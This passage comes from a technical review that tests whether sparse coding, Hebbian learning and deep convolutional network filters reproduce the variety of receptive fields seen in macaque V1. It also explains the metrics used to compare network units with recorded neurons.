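The comparison needs care because a unit's basis function is the pattern it adds to the reconstruction, while its receptive field is the pattern that drives it. The two differ when basis functions overlap. For independent component analysis, inverting the matrix of basis functions gives the receptive fields. For sparse coding, the receptive fields can be mapped by showing the model spots, as a physiologist would show them to a cell. Ringach also derived an approximation for weak stimuli, for which the network is nearly linear. The receptive fields are then approximately the rows of (ΦᵀΦ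 + μ1)⁻¹Φᵀ, where the columns of Φ are the basis functions, 1 is the identity matrix and μ is a positive constant. Fields from this formula had a correlation of 0.89 with the mapped ones.

In the plot of n_y against n_x, the fields from independent component analysis fell almost on one point, so they were nearly copies of a single shape at different positions, orientations and sizes. The sparse coding fields were more scattered. Most fields from both models had more stripes than those of the macaque cells, and neither model produced many of the blob-like, broadly tuned fields that are common in V1. In both models, the fields varied much more in their preferences than in sharpness of tuning or shape.

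Ringach pointed out that the learned shapes depend on the choice of photographs, the filtering and the algorithm, and that squared error is a poor measure of how similar two images look to a person. He did not conclude that the principle was wrong. Researchers later built two models to match his data.

### Penalising the number of active units

Rehn and Sommer (2007) changed the cost of activity. The penalty log(1 + x²) is nearly flat around zero, so a unit can have a small coefficient almost for free, and many units do. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price c for each active unit, however active it was:

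E = ½ Σ (error)² + c × (number of active units)

With basis functions of length 1, a unit with coefficient a reduces the error term by at most a²/2. Switching it on lowers the objective only if a²/2 exceeds the penalty c, so every nonzero coefficient is larger than √(2c) in magnitude. Only a few units are active for each image, and each one learns from a small, tightly selected set of patches.

The receptive fields in Rehn and Sommer's model ranged from unoriented blobs to fields with many stripes, and in the plot of n_y against n_x they covered much the same region as 146 macaque cells from Ringach's laboratory. When Rehn and Sommer trained the older model with the same number of units (three times the number of pixels) on photographs with the same whitening, it again produced a narrow range of edge detectors. Their own model formed both symmetric and antisymmetric fields, as macaque V1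 does, though the two clusters were more pronounced than in the animals.

Rehn and Sommer's comparison of two penalties is fairly clean, but it is a weaker test of whether the model predicts V1. For each model, they tried penalty weights across several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose fields best matched the macaque data. The model's success therefore shows that some weight reproduces the macaque range. A match at a weight fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

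### SAILnet

In these models, each weight changes according to the reconstruction error, which depends on the activity and weights of every other unit. A synapse in the brain is unlikely to have access to that information. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, therefore built SAILnet (Sparse And Independent Local network), in which each connection changes only according to its own strength and the activity at its two ends.

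SAILnet's units fire discrete spikes. Each one adds up its input from the image, subtracts inhibition from other units, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. After each image, three rules apply:

ΔQ_ik = β n_i (X_k − n_i Q_ik)

ΔW_ij = α (n_i n_j − p²)

ΔT_i = γ (n_i − p)

Here n_i is the number of spikes from unit i, X_k is the brightness of pixel k, p is a target number of spikes per image, and α, β and γ are learning rates. The first rule strengthens the weight Q_ik from a pixel to a unit when both are active. The second strengthens the inhibition W_ij between two units that fire together more often than chance. The third raises a unit's threshold T_i if the unit fires too often and lowers the threshold if the unit fires too rarely.

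These rules approximate sparse coding when activity is rare and uncorrelated. The full error at pixel k is X_k minus the contributions of all units, whereas the local rule subtracts only the unit's own contribution, n_i Q_ik. If units fire independently with mean spike count p, the average product of two units' counts is p², so the missing contributions have little effect when p is small.

Zylberberg and colleagues trained 1,536 units on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, or six units per pixel. An average patch drew only 75 spikes from the whole network, or about one spike per unit every 20 patches. The fields included small unoriented blobs, Gabor-like fields with several stripes, and long edge detectors. They fitted Gabor functions and plotted n_x and n_y for 299 model fields and 116 macaque fields. The model's points covered the whole region that the macaque points occupied.

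They concluded that the model accounts for the full diversity of simple-cell shapes, but the comparison supports a narrower claim. The plot omits more than half of the 250 macaque fields because the Gabor fit failed, so it gives no evidence about their shapes. A model can also cover the same region of the plot as the cortex without matching the proportions of each shape, for example if 5% of the model's fields were blobs but half of the cortex's were.

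Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, avoided the first problem by not fitting Gabor functions. For each of the 250 macaque fields, they shifted, rotated and rescaled every model field to find the best match, and recorded how much of the variation between pixels it explained. Because the recorded fields are noisy, they repeated the procedure with the other 249 macaque fields in place of the model's to estimate how good a match they could realistically expect.

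The model fields matched the macaque fields slightly less well than the macaque fields matched one another. The difference was statistically significant, and a few macaque fields had no good match in the model. This is a good result for a network with only 250 units, about one per pixel. But the test only checks whether each macaque field has a counterpart in the model, so extra model shapes that never occur in V1 would not lower the score.

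### How the number of units changes the variety

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) defines a code as overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The basis functions then overlap, and many sets of coefficients reproduce the same image. The penalty on activity picks one of them. The toy case above is overcomplete because it has two pixels and three functions. The image (4, 3) has at least two exact codes, one with 4 and 3 on the first two units and another with 5 on the third alone. The extra function can specialise in a combination that the other two could already express.

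Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, showed how variety grows with network size. They scored Gabor shapes of every length and width by how well each satisfied the learning rule for a single unit. The score varied smoothly with shape and had one peak. A unit that learned alone ended near the peak, usually with a horizontal or vertical field. When 50 units inhibited one another, they couldn't all have the same field, so they spread to other positions and some took other orientations. With 1,000 units, the fields covered many combinations of position, orientation and length, including shapes some way from the peak. On this account, much of the diversity comes from units competing once the best shapes are taken.

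If this is right, the size of V1 matters a great deal. Rehn and Sommer cite an anatomical estimate that about 100,000 V1 neurons process the signals from a 14 × 14 array of input fibres. That is about 500 neurons per input, compared with six in SAILnet.

A convolutional model repeats each filter at every position. A filter of 9 × 9 pixels fits into a patch of 25 × 25 pixels in 289 places, so 64 filters give over 18,000 coefficients for 625 pixels, a very overcomplete code with only 64 shapes. In *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) trained such models on natural scenes, using 16 to 256 filters. The learned filters included edges, corners, curves, crosses and blobs, but beyond a certain number, additional filters mostly duplicated existing shapes.

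### Predicting V1 neurons with learned filters

Wu and colleagues then tested whether this wider set of shapes describes real neurons better than Gabor functions do. They used Tang and colleagues' recordings from two macaques, in which many cells prefer corners or curves to any bar. They kept 781 neurons from one animal and 632 from the other.

For each neuron, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to predict its responses. The first layer had 24 fixed filters, and only the later weights were trained. The filters were either Gabor functions at three scales and eight orientations or filters learned from natural scenes without neural data. The two sets covered similar ranges of spatial frequency. The researchers scored each network by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to shapes left out of training.

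A cell counted as "orientation-tuned" if a single bar or edge drove it above half its peak response, and as "higher-order" if only more complex shapes did.

| Average correlation | Gabor filters | Learned filters | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monkey, orientation-tuned cells | 0.389 | 0.424 | 9% |
| First monkey, higher-order cells | 0.319 | 0.408 | 28% |
| Second monkey, orientation-tuned cells | 0.544 | 0.588 | 8% |
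| Second monkey, higher-order cells | 0.387 | 0.488 | 26% |

The learned filters helped all cells, but helped the higher-order cells about three times as much. A network that learned nine first-layer filters from the neuron's own data did about as well as the network with fixed learned filters, despite having twice as many trainable parameters.

The result is good evidence that Gabor functions are too limited a set of filters to describe these neurons, but weaker evidence for sparse coding in particular. The variety of the filters seems to matter more than their source. Different random subsets of the learned filters worked about equally well, and adding just three blob-shaped filters to the Gabor set improved its predictions. First-layer filters from AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs, also did better than Gabor functions, though not as well as the sparse coding filters.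 The stimuli were also artificial shapes full of corners and curves, which may have favoured filters with similar features.

### Many learning rules amount to one

Rules that look quite different lead to similar fields, and Brito and Gerstner's explanation is that most of them are versions of nonlinear Hebbian learning. In Hebbian learning, a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. Suppose that a unit with weights w and input x responds with y = g(w · x), as in the linear–nonlinear model, and that its weights change by Δw ∝ x h(y), where h describes how learning depends on the response. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

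Δw ∝ x f(w · x), where f(u) = h(g(u))

Only the combined function f matters, and each of the following models is a particular choice of f. In sparse coding with a single unit, h is linear and g has a threshold, which comes from the penalty on activity. In independent component analysis, g is linear and h is nonlinear. In a model of spiking neurons with realistic synapses, both g and h are nonlinear.

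The rule moves the weights towards a maximum of the average of F(w · x), where F is the integral of f. Comparing two directions in image space that both have variance 1 shows which kind it favours. Along the first, w · x follows a Gaussian distribution, and along the second it follows a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails.

| Combined function f(u) | F(u) | Average of F, Gaussian | Average of F, Laplacian |
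|---|---|---|---|
| u | u²/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| u³ | u⁴/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| −u³ | −u⁴/4 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

A linear learning rule favours neither the direction with long-tailed responses nor the one with Gaussian responses. The cubic rule favours the long-tailed direction, and its negative favours the Gaussian one. In whitened photographs, the long-tailed directions are localised, oriented edges, because an edge filter responds strongly to a few patches and hardly at all to most. Filters with random patterns give nearly Gaussian responses.

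Brito and Gerstner tested ten functions and their negatives on whitened natural-image patches. All but the linear function and two symmetric ones led to localised, oriented fields, and the negatives of those seven led to random patterns. A single unit could learn such a field, so an edge detector can form without an overcomplete code or competition between units. The choice of function somewhat affected the shape of the fields (a penalty on the number of active units gave shorter ones, for example), but network size and whitening had larger effects. When the whitening was imperfect, small networks learned patterns that spread across the whole patch, much like principal components.

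### When localised fields form

Whereas Brito and Gerstner varied the learning rule on a fixed set of images, other work keeps the rule fixed and varies the images, using networks with no objective of sparseness or independence. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with 100 hidden units to sort artificial images into two classes that differed only in the distance over which pixels tended to match. They made each image by drawing smooth random noise and passing each pixel through a function that flattens out at both ends. Strong flattening produces patches of nearly uniform light and dark with sharp borders.

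About half of the hidden units developed localised fields, and the rest developed wave patterns across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with Gaussian noise that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels. The network did the task almost as well, but no localised fields formed.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, explained why a single unit's weights form either a bump or a wave early in training. One influence on the weights only limits their overall size. The other boosts each weight by an amount that depends on the weights around it. If the boost grows more than proportionally with those surrounding weights, a group of neighbouring weights that starts slightly larger outgrows the rest until one bump remains. If it grows less than proportionally, differences even out and the weights form a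 wave.

Whether the fields become localised or wave-like depends on the distribution of values at a single pixel, and roughly on that distribution's excess kurtosis. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with long tails, and −2, the lowest possible value, for a pixel that takes only two equally likely values. Localised fields form when it is sufficiently negative. In simulations with ten hidden units, the fields were localised at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and wave-like at 3.28.

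Lufkin and colleagues also proved that, for distributions whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, the unit learns a wave under mild conditions, however long-tailed its summed input w · x is. This held even in an example where the summed input had infinite kurtosis. Long tails in the summed input are therefore not enough to produce a localised field in this kind of network, which complicates the Hebbian account. Independent component analysis did find localised fields in artificial data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66 at each pixel, where the theory predicts that the network would not.

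Lufkin and colleagues analyzed only where a field is, not its orientation or phase. They treated the input as a one-dimensional row of pixels and did not examine the distribution of field shapes.

### Edge-like fields as evidence

Sparse coding with any of several penalties, independent component analysis, and a broad class of single-unit Hebbian rules are all likely to produce edge-like receptive fields. Such fields also appear in networks trained only to classify photographs. Because so many processes can produce them, finding edge-like fields in V1 does little to show which of these processes, if any, shaped it.

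Gabor-like receptive fields are some evidence against principal component analysis, linear learning on whitened images, and about half of the possible nonlinear rules. Similarly, Gabor-like filters in the first layer of an artificial network suggest that it learned from images with sharp edges, using a rule sensitive to more than pairwise correlations. They are weak evidence that the network resembles V1 in other ways.

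Defenders of sparse coding can reasonably argue that matching the full distribution of receptive-field shapes is a harder test than producing edges. Ringach's data exposed a fault in models already known to produce edge-like receptive fields. Rehn and Sommer held network size and whitening constant, and the two penalties gave visibly different distributions, so shape can evidently distinguish two fully specified models.

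Distinguishing between two principles is harder, because the same principle gives different distributions at different settings. According to Zylberberg and colleagues, sparse coding with the |x| penalty can produce the same qualitative variety as Rehn and Sommer's model if it has four times as many units as pixels. The early models may therefore have failed both because of their penalty and because they had too few units. Brito and Gerstner conclude more generally that shape diversity "cannot easily distinguish between models either". SAILnet's success adds little independent support, since its rules approximately minimise the same objective as Rehn and Sommer's model.

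The reply would be stronger if modellers set the number of units, the whitening and the level of activity from measurements of the animal, and then compared whole distributions, including how often each shape occurs. None of the comparisons above does this. The macaque sample of a few hundred fields would limit how small a difference such a test could detect.

Two other proposed tests are also weak. The first test is whether a model reproduces the effects of abnormal rearing, such as V1 cells coming to respond to only one eye in animals with a squint. Brito and Gerstner simulated a squint by giving the two eyes non-overlapping patches, and a field that responded to one eye scored best among the candidates under all five functions they tried. The second test is whether a model matches changes in sparseness during development. Activity in the visual cortex of young ferrets becomes less sparse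 as they mature, which seems to contradict a theory in which learning makes activity sparser. But Zylberberg and DeWeese showed that both SAILnet and the original sparse coding model can become either more or less sparse during learning, depending on their starting weights and thresholds, and SAILnet's final fields fit the macaque data equally well either way.

Responses that a linear receptive field can't capture may distinguish better between models. In 1996, Olshausen and Field named direction selectivity and the nonlinear responses of complex cells as open challenges. In 2013, Zylberberg and DeWeese still found it unclear how sparse coding could account for many properties of complex cells.

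## Reading the learned filters directly

Researchers can view the first-layer filters of an image-recognition network without showing it an image. The input to that layer has three channels (red, green and blue), so each filter's weights form a small colour picture. Deeper filters are harder to read, except in one family of networks that keeps its spatial filters separate at every depth.

### The first layer of AlexNet

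AlexNet won a 2012 contest to sort photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures, into 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels. Many are striped patches that resemble Gabor functions at various orientations and spatial frequencies. Others are blobs or edges that set one colour against another. The comparison with cortex was obvious because V1 also has oriented cells and cells excited by one colour and suppressed by an opposing colour.

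Some of the variety in AlexNet's first-layer filters came from its wiring. Its designers split the network across two graphics processors with few connections between the halves. In every training run, the filters on one processor came out mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured. This hardware decision therefore partly determines how often colour and orientation occur together in the filters.

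The training task also affects which filters a network learns. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an AlexNet trained without human labels, using groupings of its own outputs as labels. With raw colour images, most first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge detectors formed when the images first went through a Sobel filter, a fixed step that picks out changes in brightness.

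### Depthwise filters

In an ordinary convolutional layer, each output channel has a separate small kernel for every input channel and adds up the results. A layer with 96 input channels, 96 output channels and 7 × 7 kernels has 9,216 kernels and 451,584 weights. A single kernel is hard to interpret without the other 95 that feed the same output channel.

Depthwise-separable networks split this work into two steps. A depthwise step applies one spatial filter to each channel, and a pointwise step then forms weighted sums of the channels at each position. The same layer needs 96 spatial filters and 13,920 weights in all. Each filter can be viewed as a small picture, even in the last layer.

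Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, compared random samples of ordinary and depthwise kernels. The ordinary kernels looked like noise beyond the first layer, whereas the depthwise kernels repeated the same few patterns. To sort the depthwise kernels, the researchers collected over a million of each size from many trained networks. They subtracted each kernel's mean, scaled the result to length 1, and trained an autoencoder to compress it into a single number between 0 and 1 and rebuild it from that number. They then decoded 500 evenly spaced numbers and labelled stretches of the resulting sequence of kernels by hand.

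The most common pattern was a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a broad one, which gives a bright centre and a dark surround or the reverse. Crosses were the next most common, followed by first derivatives, which are light on one side and dark on the other, like an edge. A few filters were second derivatives, which look like bars. *Neural Echos*, an earlier paper by the same group, compared depthwise kernels with receptive fields in the retina, which seems a closer match than the cortex for the centre-surround patterns.

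A kernel counted as classified if its cosine dissimilarity to some decoded picture was below 0.3. Because the kernels have zero mean, this means a correlation above 0.7, so a kernel could pass when the picture explained only about half of the variation among its weights. The method classified 97% of the kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a recent network with 6,624 depthwise filters. It classified 81% in HorNet Tiny and 57% in ConvMixer. Only 82% passed in ConvNeXt V2 Huge, which is much larger and more accurate than ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. This result doesn't fit Babaiee and colleagues' suggestion that more accurate networks have cleaner kernels.

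The procedure gives good evidence that the kernels are repetitive, but weaker evidence that they fall into distinct types, because it reduces each kernel to a single number and a person chose the boundaries between types. The analysis also left out each network's first layer, an ordinary convolution whose Gabor-like filters make it the layer most often compared with V1.

### The master key filters hypothesis

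Babaiee and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, proposed that some sets of filters are general for visual data, and that depthwise filters tend to converge to them regardless of dataset, task or architecture. This contradicts the common view that filters become more specialised with depth.

In one test, a ConvNeXt Tiny learned the man-made categories of ImageNet, and a second one received its depthwise filters, frozen, and learned the natural categories. The second network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that learned its own filters. Shuffling the transferred filters across layers gave 86.2%, and using only the filters of the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, gave 86.9%. In another test, filters learned from photographs of food worked 9.5 percentage points better for recognising breeds of cats and dogs than filters learned from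 the pet photographs themselves, probably because the food dataset was about twenty times larger.

The results show that a depthwise filter isn't specific to its layer or task. They don't quite show convergence, because a network might do well with many different filter sets if its other weights can adapt, and those make up nearly all of the network. The 6,624 filters of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny contain about 325,000 of its 28 million weights, or just over 1%.

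### Eight filters in place of thousands

In a more drastic test, Babaiee and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, replaced the learned filters of a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. They decoded 50 evenly spaced codes from a similar autoencoder to get candidate filters. For each learned filter f, they found the candidate f′ and the numbers a and b that brought af′ + b closest to f, then replaced f with af′ + b. They then removed candidates one at a time, always dropping the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight remained. After a second search around the best ten, they settled on eight.

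Lindeberg, whose mathematical model of V1 cells appeared earlier, then joined two of the group's members to describe the eight filters by formula. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, start from a discrete version of the Gaussian blur. In one dimension its weights are

T(n; σ) = e^(−σ²) I_n(σ²)

where n is the distance from the centre in pixels, σ is the width of the blur, and I_n is a standard function called the modified Bessel function. The two-dimensional kernel T(m, n) is the product of a horizontal and a vertical one. Seven of the eight models are this blur or a difference between shifted copies of it, and the eighth sharpens the image.

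| Idealised filter | Formula | Filters of this class in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Four one-sided differences (right, left, up, down) | e.g. T(m+1, n) − T(m, n) | 674 |
| Centred horizontal difference | [T(m+1, n) − T(m−1, n)]/2 | 154 |
| Centred vertical difference | [T(m, n+1) − T(m, n−1)]/2 | 705 |
| Sharpening | single central pixel − γ × (discrete Laplacian of T) | 915 |
| Blur | T(m, n) | 4,176 |

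The Laplacian in the sharpening filter is the sum of the second differences in the two directions, and γ, about 0.52, sets how much of it to subtract. The one-sided and centred differences approximate first derivatives of a Gaussian. Lindeberg and colleagues tried six ways of setting the widths. The best one matched the spread of each idealised filter's weights to that of the learned filter. It gave σ between 0.46 and 0.76 pixels for the one-sided differences and about 1 pixel for the centred ones. The fits are decent but not exact. For example, one learned one-sided filter responds to brightness changes at right angles to its preferred direction about 30% as strongly as to changes along it.

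These scales are very fine. At the fitted blur of σ = 0.6, the central pixel has 52% of the total weight and each of its four nearest neighbours has 9%. The most common class, which makes up 63% of the filters, therefore passes its input through almost unchanged, although the widths varied a lot when the researchers let the network adjust them.

The accuracies on ImageNet for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny were as follows.

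| Depthwise filters | Swapped into the trained network | Frozen while the rest trained |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,624 learned filters | 83.0% (no swap) | 82.79% (not frozen) |
| Eight learned master key filters | 76.7% | 82.70% |
| Eight idealised filters | 65.7% | 82.55% |
| Eight random filters | 0.1% | not tested |

Swapping in the idealised filters lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, while swapping in the eight learned filters lowered it by 6. When the other weights were trained to adapt to the idealised filters, accuracy fell by only 0.25 points. Training the filter widths too recovered 0.06 points.

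The frozen-filter result is impressive, but it doesn't test whether a network would find these eight shapes unaided. Lindeberg and colleagues took the assignment of shapes to channels from a fully trained network, and started the remaining weights from a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The table also has no entry for a network trained with random filters from the beginning, only for a trained network whose filters were replaced with random ones, which ruins it. Without that control, the 82.55% result shows that eight simple filters are enough, but leaves open how much the choice of these particular shapes matters.

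The sufficiency result has some independent support. *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) found Gaussian-like kernels in the downsampling layers of several depthwise networks, and used its own eight fixed kernels, six for edges and two for blurring.

### What eight classes say about diversity

The eight filters are much less diverse in shape than receptive fields in V1. All the oriented ones are aligned with the pixel grid, and filters in the same class differ only in blur width. The receptive fields of macaque simple cells range from round blobs to fields with several long stripes. Lindeberg also found that a mixture of Gaussian derivatives up to fourth order fits published distributions of orientation selectivity in V1 better than a mixture that stops at second order. The eight filters stop at first order, except for the Laplacian in the sharpening filter,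 which has no preferred orientation.

Some of the variety that the eight filters discard is probably noise. On a dataset of only 3,680 pet photographs, a small ConvNeXt reached 36.3% accuracy when it learned its own filters and 66.4% when it used the eight frozen filters. More variety in learned weights does not always mean a richer set of features.

Kernel size also limits the shapes a filter can take. The finest stripes a pixel grid can carry have a period of two pixels, so a 7 × 7 kernel holds at most three and a half cycles, and a 3 × 3 kernel one and a half. The stripes also can't be longer than the kernel. A unit that prefers many cycles or a long contour has to get that preference from several layers together, so it won't be visible in any single kernel.

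The lack of oblique filters is less of a limit than it looks. The derivative of an image in any direction φ is a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical derivatives:

∂_φ = cos φ ∂_x + sin φ ∂_y

A pointwise step can form such sums, but Lindeberg and colleagues caution that the network applies each depthwise filter to a different channel, so the sum is an exact oblique derivative only if the channels carry the same map. They think the formula describes what the population can span, not any particular unit.

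### From filters to receptive fields

The weights of a first-layer filter are the linear part of its unit's receptive field. A tenth-layer filter acts on the output of the nine layers below it, which is already selective for certain features, so its weights alone don't show what its unit responds to in the image. A two-layer network is enough to show the difference.

When a unit's filter is a centred horizontal difference, its peak response to a drifting grating of coarse stripes falls off as cos θ, where θ is the stripes' tilt from vertical. The grating's brightness at one moment is cos[2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ)], where f is its spatial frequency. For coarse stripes, the filter approximates a derivative with respect to x, which multiplies the amplitude by 2πf cos θ. A blur that is equal in all directions weakens the response to every orientation by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the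 tuning.

If the pointwise step passes this channel on unchanged and the next layer applies the same filter again, the response gains a second factor of cos θ. In pixels, applying the kernel (−½, 0, ½) twice is equivalent to applying (¼, 0, −½, 0, ¼), a dark stripe between two bright ones, so the two edge detectors together form a bar detector. A network can then subtract a constant, which is half of the peak response in this example, and set negative values to zero.

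| Unit | Peak response at angle θ | Half-width at 71% of peak | Circular variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One horizontal difference | cos θ | 45° | 0.67 |
| Two horizontal differences | cos² θ | 33° | 0.50 |
| Two horizontal differences, then a threshold | cos² θ − ½, or 0 if negative | 22.5° | 0.21 |
| A horizontal, then a vertical difference | ½ \|sin 2θ\| | 22.5° around each of two peaks | 1 |

The first three units have the same spatial kernel and no other filter, but their circular variances range from 0.67, slightly above the macaque median of 0.61, to 0.21, which indicates sharper tuning than in most V1 cells. The threshold accounts for more of the change than the second filter does, but pictures of the kernels don't show it.

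The last unit responds equally to the two diagonals and not at all to horizontal or vertical stripes. Its circular variance is 1, the same as for a unit with no orientation preference, because the two peaks cancel. A list of the network's kernels would contain two edge detectors at right angles, neither of which prefers a diagonal, and would not show the unit's sharp tuning or its preference for diagonals.

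Real networks repeat this step many times and mix hundreds of channels in between. *Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) matched the activity of units in a 26-layer depthwise network to labelled concepts in images. In layers 18 to 22, the depthwise units responded to object parts and whole objects. A unit whose kernel does little more than blur can therefore be selective for something quite complex, inheriting nearly all of that selectivity from earlier layers.

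If the network were linear, multiplying the weights of successive layers would give the true receptive field. With thresholds between layers, the effective filter depends on which units are active, and therefore on the image. *The Neural Echo* (Wang, Gaa and colleagues, 2026) computes such effective filters for whole networks by working out how a small change at one place in the input affects the output. This gives a different filter for each position and each image. These filters describe what the network does more faithfully, but computing them requires an image as well as the weights.

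## Testing network units with the gratings used on V1 neurons

Physiologists can't read a V1 cell's weights, so they show images and record how the cell responds. The same procedure works on a unit at any depth of a network. In *Multi-scale hierarchical neural network models* (2021), Tiago Marques, Martin Schrimpf and James DiCarlo repeated the classic V1 experiments on image-recognition networks and compared the results with published distributions from macaques.

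Most comparisons of networks with cortex fit a weighted sum of many units to each neuron, which can work even if no single unit resembles any single cell. Marques and colleagues instead treated each unit as a model of one neuron, and a whole layer as a model of the V1 population.

### Making a layer into a model of V1

The input to an image network has a size in pixels but not in degrees of visual angle. A unit's preferred spatial frequency and receptive-field size therefore can't be expressed in terms of visual angle until researchers choose how much of the visual field the image covers. Marques and colleagues tried four fields of view between 4° and 10° for inputs of 224 × 224 pixels. The table shows how much this choice matters for a unit that prefers stripes with a period of 8 pixels.

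| Field of view | Pixels per degree | Preferred frequency of the unit | Finest stripes the input can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 56 | 7 cycles per degree | 28 cycles per degree |
| 8° | 28 | 3.5 cycles per degree | 14 cycles per degree |
| 10° | 22.4 | 2.8 cycles per degree | 11.2 cycles per degree |

De Valois and colleagues found V1 cells with preferred frequencies up to 15 cycles per degree. If the network's input image is assumed to span 10°, no unit can have a preferred frequency that high, whatever the network has learned. Orientation tuning doesn't depend on the assumed field of view, because rescaling an image doesn't change its angles.

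To decide which layer to treat as V1, the researchers tried many early and intermediate layers of 13 networks: AlexNet, two VGG networks, two CORnets, three ordinary ResNets, two BagNets, and three more versions of ResNet-50. Two of those versions were trained on images with altered textures, and the third on images with small perturbations designed to fool it (adversarial training). Each layer at each field of view counted as one candidate V1, so 184 layers at four fields of view gave 736 candidates. Each candidate had between 10,000 and 3 million units.

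The researchers then sampled units as an electrode samples cells, ignoring which channel a unit came from. They flashed gratings a third of a degree across at points on a grid to locate each unit's receptive field, and kept the units whose fields were centred within 0.15° of one chosen location. A single location is enough because a convolutional layer repeats the same filters everywhere. For the same reason, a sample of 300 units from a layer with 64 channels contains many near-duplicates. Comparing histograms doesn't reveal this duplication.

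The stimuli for each unit included 4,512 gratings in three sets, which varied orientation, spatial frequency and size. Every grating came in eight phases, which are used to compute F1 and F0. The stimuli also included 225 naturalistic textures, 225 noise images with the same overall mix of orientations and frequencies, and a uniform grey image to measure the baseline.

Activations have no natural unit, so Marques and colleagues converted them to spikes per second with one scale and one offset per layer. They chose these so that the layer's median response to grey was 0.82 spikes per second and its median peak response to gratings was 33.8, as in the recordings by Ringach and colleagues. For a layer whose median activation is 0 for grey and 1.1 for each unit's best grating, the conversion is about 30 × activation + 0.8. The calculation of circular variance therefore includes a baseline, as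 it does for the monkey neurons. The researchers also discarded weakly responding units, using a criterion modelled on that of each original study.

### The 22 properties

The monkey data came from seven studies published between 1976 and 2016 and cover only cells within 5° of the centre of gaze. The researchers read most of the distributions off the published figures with a digitising tool.

| Group | Properties |
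|---|---|
| Orientation tuning | preferred orientation; circular variance; orientation selectivity; half-width; response at right angles ÷ preferred response; circular variance ÷ half-width; the right-angle ratio minus circular variance |
| Spatial frequency tuning | preferred frequency; frequency selectivity; bandwidth |
| Receptive-field size | size of the grating that drives the cell best; diameter of the surround |
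| Surround modulation | surround suppression index |
| Texture modulation | how much more strongly the cell responds to textures than to noise; the same with the sign removed |
| Response selectivity | F1/F0; selectivity, sparseness and variance ratio for texture images |
| Response magnitude | highest mean response to gratings, to textures and to noise |

This list covers much more of functional diversity than a plot of n_y against n_x, including nonlinear effects that first-layer weights would not reveal. Nearly all the measures cover one property at a time, so a layer can match the separate histograms and still have the wrong combinations of properties in individual units. The exceptions are the two orientation measures that combine circular variance with another number, which partly test whether sharp peaks and low plateaus occur together.

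Marques and colleagues gave each candidate a composite score by averaging the scores within each of seven groups of properties and then averaging the seven results. The suppression index is the only property in the surround modulation group, while circular variance is one of seven in the orientation tuning group, so the suppression index counts seven times as much.

### The similarity score

The score for one property starts from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (KS), which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A cumulative distribution gives, for each value, the share of cells at or below it. The full formula is

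score = (1 − K_ME) / (1 − K_EE)

where K_ME is the distance between the model and the experiment, divided by the largest distance that any model could have from that experiment. K_EE is the same quantity for the difference to be expected between one biological experiment and another. The researchers estimated it by bootstrapping, that is, by repeatedly drawing new samples from the recorded cells. A score of 1 means that the model differs from the data no more than a repeat of the experiment would.

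Here is an invented example for circular variance, with 100 cells and 100 units.

| Circular variance | Cells | Units | Cells, running total | Units, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 35 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The largest gap is 25 out of 100, so KS = 0.25. The worst possible model would put every unit in the lowest bin, where the gap would be 100 − 20 = 80, or 0.80. Dividing gives K_ME = 0.25/0.80 = 0.31. If two samples of monkey cells typically differ by 0.08, then K_EE = 0.08/0.80 = 0.10, and

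score = (1 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.76.

In this example, 40% of the cells but only 15% of the units have a circular variance below 0.5. A network can therefore score 0.76 and still lack most of the sharply tuned end of the population.

A population with no diversity in a property can still score well above zero. Suppose that all 100 units are identical and fall in the third bin, which contains the median cell. The gaps are then 20, 40 and 30, KS is 0.40, K_ME is 0.50, and the score is 0.56. With many narrow bins, identical units at the median would also score a little over one half. The useful part of the range for judging diversity is therefore roughly its upper half.

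Rare cells barely affect the score. If a network lacked the most sharply tuned 5% of cells but were otherwise perfect, the gap would be at most 0.05, less than the difference between two monkey samples in the example. This is partly because the samples are small. The frequency-tuning data from one study come from 87 cells, and the texture data from about a hundred. Marques and colleagues note that smaller samples lower the ceiling and narrow the range of scores that models can get. In their own sampling, they drew as many network units as the original study had cells and repeated the draw 1,000 times.

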